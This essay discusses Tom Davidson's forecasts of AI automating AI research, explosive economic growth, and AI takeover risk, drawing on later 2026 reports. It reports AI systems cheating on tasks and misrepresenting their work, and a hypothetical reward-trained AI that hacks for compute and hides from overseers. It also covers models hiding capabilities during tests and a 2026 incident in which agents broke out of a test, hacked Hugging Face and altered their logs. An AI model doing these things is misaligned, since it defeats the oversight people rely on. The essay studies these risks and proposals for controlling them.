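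Forethought also considers whether AI that is brilliant at AI research would be good at other work, for which AI companies have little data. Davidson answers that AI researchers could invent an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. He is less confident about the earlier stage of fully automating AI research itself. A lack of data may well delay it, because there are plenty of examples of how to write code but few of how to choose a promising research question.

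In Davidson's formula, the tasks that AI can't do always limit output until the last one is automated. He studied this problem with Halperin, Houlden and Korinek in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), which covers hardware as well as software. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, an explosion is possible in principle even while people still do some tasks, if automation advances fast enough in both areas. The paper defines an explosion as growth that would reach infinity in a finite time. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate or how much they will slow research.

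Even if none of this prevents an explosion, r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Tillman and Davidson discuss one estimate of how far software could improve, under which an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and spend a million years learning. Tillman doubts the estimate, which extrapolates from Chinchilla scaling, a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and the amount of training data.

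### The evidence by late 2026

Davidson thought it really likely that by the end of the decade AI would be very profitable, would significantly accelerate AI research, or both. This forecast is cautious, since profits alone would satisfy it. He also described a more demanding scenario, in which AI makes the people who work on AI about five times as productive within 10 to 15 years, possibly sooner.

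AI has certainly taken over a lot of the work. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) reports that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This second measure relies on ratings by the company's own models.

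The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that AI can complete. According to Chan and colleagues, this time doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster rate continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take an expert several months.

However, models that do well on tests do not always make people more productive at work. OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which take experienced researchers hours or days. Models also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people still have to step in.

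OpenAI says its staff use AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google says its staff use it in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas. But wide use does not show how much faster AI itself is improving. The companies hold most of the data that would show this, and Chan and colleagues describe what the companies publish as incomplete and uneven.

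Under Davidson's formula, a lot of automation could still have little visible effect. If 26% of research tasks were automated in his sense, output would be 1.35 to 2.5 times as high. At the lower end, after allowing for duplicated work, progress would be only about 23% faster, which would be easy to miss. AI that writes 80% of the code is not doing 80% of the research, because people still decide what to build and check whether it works.

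Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains were not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. They think people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. They say automation might soon trigger an explosion, but they don't predict that it will.

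## Explosive economic growth and how to prepare for it

Davidson's forecast ends when AI can do all cognitive tasks. If people keep control of that AI, he expects explosive growth next, meaning a world economy that grows about ten times as fast as it has over the last century. He asks listeners to imagine the technical changes of the past 50 years happening in five. In that time, people would go from the slow, basic computers of 1970 to modern laptops, the internet and smartphones.

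*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising at least 30% above its previous peak within a year, so a recovery from a disaster doesn't count. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, roughly the historical rate, but in under three years at 30%.

Davidson expects that soon after AGI, AI will be able to do the work of billions of top researchers, compared with the tens of millions of people who work in research and development today. Even if only a tenth of that capacity went to new technology, research effort would be at least ten times as large as it is now. The AIs might also think 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and a company could copy its best AI researcher as often as it liked. Davidson concludes that the world would produce about 100 times as many good ideas each year and that technology would improve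 at least ten times as fast. The lower figure allows for some ideas taking a long time to reach use.

### Experiments, ideas and materials

Research also takes experiments, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a drug trial. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if AIs doing research could run only a limited number of experiments, they would put enormous effort into each one. They could spend months planning it, give laboratory staff exact instructions and analyse the results from every angle. Laboratories could run through the night, at first with well-paid unskilled workers and later with robots.

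Running experiments 24 hours a day instead of eight only triples their number, so each one would also have to be more than three times as informative to make research ten times as fast. That seems possible in chemistry but is much less clear in medicine, where a trial may last five years because it takes that long to see whether patients stay well. Davidson agrees that experiments on people would be particularly hard to speed up. He suggests that AI could learn a lot about psychology from interviews and existing data, and could eventually experiment on simulated copies of volunteers' brains, though nobody knows how to make them.

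Ideas are also getting harder to find. According to Davidson, the scientific workforce has grown by 4% or 5% a year for 80 years, making it 23 to 50 times as large, yet technology has, if anything, advanced more slowly. Einstein made several major breakthroughs while working as a patent clerk, whereas today's physicists need the huge machines at CERN to make much smaller advances. Davidson still thinks a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would cause a surge, since they would take time to use up the easier ideas. He doesn't expect the surge to end soon, because AI can also work on making more and better AI. A workforce that doubles every year can keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even though one growing at 5% couldn't.

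Some of this work would require robots. Davidson estimates that manufacturers could build about a billion 50-kilogram robots a year with the same weight of material that carmakers use now. People he asked guessed that a factory could make a copy of itself in months, though he hadn't seen a good analysis of this. He also notes that insects can double their numbers in days or weeks, which proves that such fast copying is physically possible but is little help in predicting when engineers could achieve it.

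Davidson expects AI to find substitutes for most scarce materials, as people usually have. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use and has nearly 100 times as much habitable land as they have built on. Even at 30% a year, an economy takes over 17 years to grow a hundredfold. These limits would eventually end explosive growth, but they wouldn't prevent it from starting.

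### Could society refuse?

Rodriguez suggested that AI might go the way of nuclear power, which many countries largely rejected even though it could have helped a great deal with climate change. Davidson admitted that he doesn't know that history well, but he saw several differences. Countries that rejected nuclear power could burn fossil fuels or develop solar panels instead, while nothing else would offer what AGI does. Regulation made nuclear power more expensive over time, whereas better chips and algorithms keep making AI cheaper. France gained only modestly from its reactors, but a country whose technology advanced 30 times as fast as its neighbours' would soon be far ahead. He also pointed out that the United States invested in nuclear technology despite the danger when it offered military power.

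The falling cost matters most over long periods. Suppose it cost $1 trillion to get AGI and enough equipment to start building robots. A few governments could prevent that. If the cost fell to $10 billion and then to $10 million, those governments would have to stop far more people, and keep doing so forever.

Erdil and Besiroglu also think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They compare such regulation to England's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s until the 1840s, when the government gave up.

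All this is an argument against permanent refusal, but it is compatible with a delay of years or decades. Davidson wants a delay, and he thinks countries should try to agree on safety requirements that make AGI 10 or even 100 times as expensive to develop.

### The economists' dispute

Standard theories of growth support Davidson more than one might expect. Erdil and Besiroglu explain why with a feedback loop. If an economy doubles its machines, buildings and AI workers, output roughly doubles even without new technology. Research also gets twice the resources, which on their reading of US data eventually makes technology about 25% better, even though ideas are getting harder to find. Output is then about two and a half times as large, and the extra output can be invested in the next doubling. Today's economies can't sustain this loop because investment doesn't produce more human workers.

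They also find that explosive growth could happen without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. They estimate that at 2023 computing prices, running an AI equivalent to a human brain would cost about $15,000 a year. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then reach 30% growth. But if the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, which is within the range of expert estimates, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots.

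They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against high confidence in that figure. Their review is not fully independent of Davidson's work, since Open Philanthropy funded it and Davidson commented on it.

The main challenge comes from economists who think the tasks AI can't do will hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their example, if AI did a third of the economy's work, measured by value, infinitely well, GDP would rise by only 18%, because the rest of the work would still take as long as before.

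That calculation assumes no workers move to other tasks. If all the labour and equipment from the automated third went to the remaining tasks, the same equation would give a gain of about 78%. The table shows this gain for two amounts of automation and three values of ρ, Davidson's measure of bottlenecks between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's value for the whole economy is equivalent to a ρ of about −2.3.

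| Value of ρ | Output if AI does a third of tasks | Output if AI does 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (Davidson, for research) | 3.4 times as large | 1,000 times as large |
| −1 (an example from Erdil and Besiroglu) | 2.3 times as large | 100 times as large |
| −2.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.8 times as large | 27 times as large |

These are upper limits, since no AI is infinitely productive. In the bottom row, AI takes over 90% of tasks and output rises 27-fold. If that happened within ten years, growth would average about 39% a year. Over 50 years, it would average only about 7%. So people can accept that weak links are a serious problem and still disagree about explosive growth, because they disagree about how fast automation will happen.

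Jones and Tonetti's forecasts assume that change will be gradual. In one simulation, machines continue to improve relative to people as they have across American business, and growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, and growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If AI can eventually do every task, output in this second simulation becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite output is impossible, so at that point the equations no longer describe a real economy. If people always have to do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5%.

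The paper is preliminary, and some of its historical data comes from asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a method it calls heroic. More importantly, neither simulation includes anything like Davidson's three-year takeoff. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes much the same criticism and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones expects.

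But Davidson's takeoff covers only cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, including rewiring old buildings, teaching kindergarten and caring for dementia patients overnight. Explosive growth depends on robots taking over most physical work too, and the interview has much less evidence about robots than about software.

The gains from growth would not automatically reach everyone either. Davidson expects inequality to rise by default, because a few people and companies would control the AI that did the useful work. He adds that 1% of annual output could meet everyone's material needs. One percent of today's output is about $125 a person, so he must mean an economy perhaps a hundred times larger.

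### From capability to use

Industries may take years to adopt AI that can already do their work. Davidson expects AI research to adopt it first and regulated or public-facing industries last, but he gives no figure for any of these delays. He thinks they will shrink as AI improves. If a company needs six months to integrate today's AI into its operations, a more capable system might do most of the integration itself.

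The evidence from 2026 fits this order. AI writes most of the code at some of the companies that develop it. But in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they think its effect on national productivity has been small so far.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that most firms haven't adopted AI on any scale (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Some have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use it, while perhaps 10% have already gained a lot. Furman expects annual productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, and rejects the idea of a boom of 10% a year.

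In November, *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because about three quarters of the extra investment went on imports, which don't add to GDP. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the effect of the rise in the stock market.

This neither confirms nor refutes Davidson's claim. Furman's simulation measures the effect of spending money on data centres and leaves out any useful work done by the AI inside them. Davidson's claim is about a world where AI can replace researchers. Low growth now is weak evidence against it, because growth can stay ordinary for a long time even when an explosion is coming. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks almost the same for 75 years as one that never will.

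AI may become dangerous before it causes explosive growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its risks. This is because an economy needs all its essential parts to work, so an attacker only has to break one. For example, someone could use AI that was brilliant at programming and mediocre at everything else to hack the financial system.

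### The risk of a takeover

Davidson worries most about AI takeover, in which AI systems collectively control the future regardless of what people want. In his main scenario, the fivefold rise in AI researchers' productivity soon leads to AI that can do all the computer-based work of staff at companies like OpenAI and DeepMind. His conservative guess is that AI's abilities would then improve a thousandfold within a year, unless people deliberately slowed down. If the resulting hundreds of millions of AI workers had goals of their own that power would help them achieve, he doubts that people could stop them. The AIs might invent new weapons or persuade officials to hand over control of the military.

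Rodriguez asked why a system trained to be helpful would do this. Davidson gave the example of an AI that developers reward for correct answers to math problems. It might come to care about what people want, or only about the answers, and it would earn the same rewards either way. If it cared only about the answers, it might hack into other computers to get more processing power. Telling it not to harm anyone might only teach it to avoid getting caught. Davidson later added a note that he meant this as an illustration and didn't think events would go this way.

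A year before the interview, Davidson spent a morning on his estimates and put the probability of AI takeover by 2070 at a little over 10%. He told Rodriguez that if he redid them, he would say about 20%. He had come to think that sufficiently capable AI was more likely to exist by 2070, and likely to arrive within 20 years, which left less time to prepare. Both numbers are personal judgements rather than outputs of the takeoff model.

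Speed makes the danger worse because it shortens the best period for studying alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend. That period is when AI is around human level, and researchers could then find out which methods work and which tests an AI can cheat. Davidson would like progress to be especially slow at that point, but on his forecast the period might last only a few months.

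A short transition also makes it harder for rival laboratories to trust one another. If overtaking everyone took ten years, a laboratory that discovered a rival cheating after three months could still catch up. If it took six months, the rival would already be halfway to overtaking everyone. Each laboratory then has a reason to cheat first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does.

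Cooperation can make sense when the parties face the same choice repeatedly, because each can respond if the other cheats. Davidson therefore wants laboratories to be able to check on one another every week. Over a six-month transition, weekly checks would give them 26 chances to respond, compared with six if they checked monthly. But more checks help only if a week of cheating doesn't give a laboratory an irreversible lead.

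### Tests, rules and checks

The proposal Davidson found most exciting in 2023 was for companies to let outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could escape from its computer, find another to run on and earn money to keep itself going. GPT-4 did some of the steps well but got stuck on others.

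Under Davidson's plan, a company whose model failed such a test would not release it or train a more capable one until the company could make a strong case that the model was safe. It could still do safety research. He hoped companies would adopt the rules voluntarily at first and a government agency would later enforce them. The plan depends on reliable tests, but a model that can recognise a test may hide what it can do.

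At the end of the interview, Davidson suggested, very tentatively, that a team of limited AIs might be safer than one brilliant one. He compared them to ants, which together run a complicated colony that no single ant understands. A security incident in 2026 shows how this could go wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had given cybersecurity tests to about 1,200 of its AI agents. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, then tried to alter the records of what they had done. They were much more capable than the specialists Davidson had in mind, but the tests had been designed to keep them apart.

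In September 2026, Chan and colleagues recommended that policymakers prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for the effects. Davidson's co-authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to follow any new rules.

Their ideas for constraining an explosion build on those in the interview. They suggest that governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period. Governments could also prepare ways to verify that rivals are keeping an agreement, and to pause particular work in a data centre. They recognise that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing down every company except one it favoured.

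Chan and colleagues go further than the interview does on AI that companies use internally. The GPT-4 test took place before the model's public release, but a company may use a new model to develop its successor long before it releases anything. They find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies have to measure. They suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they supervise the AI that does the work. Governments could also require independent tests before a company starts using a model internally, or place inspectors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants.

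This seems the most urgent of their proposals, because the other measures depend on knowing when an explosion has begun. It would also help settle whether one is possible.

Preparing for the effects is harder to reduce to a few rules. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to make the vaccine and give it to each patient. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend paying for medical defences and writing emergency plans in advance. They also want safeguards on how governments use AI, because a leader who can automate the work of the state needs fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

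Davidson returned to the podcast in episode 215 to discuss this last danger, which he had written about with Finnveden and Hadshar in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). The paper is about how a small group could use AI to seize power.
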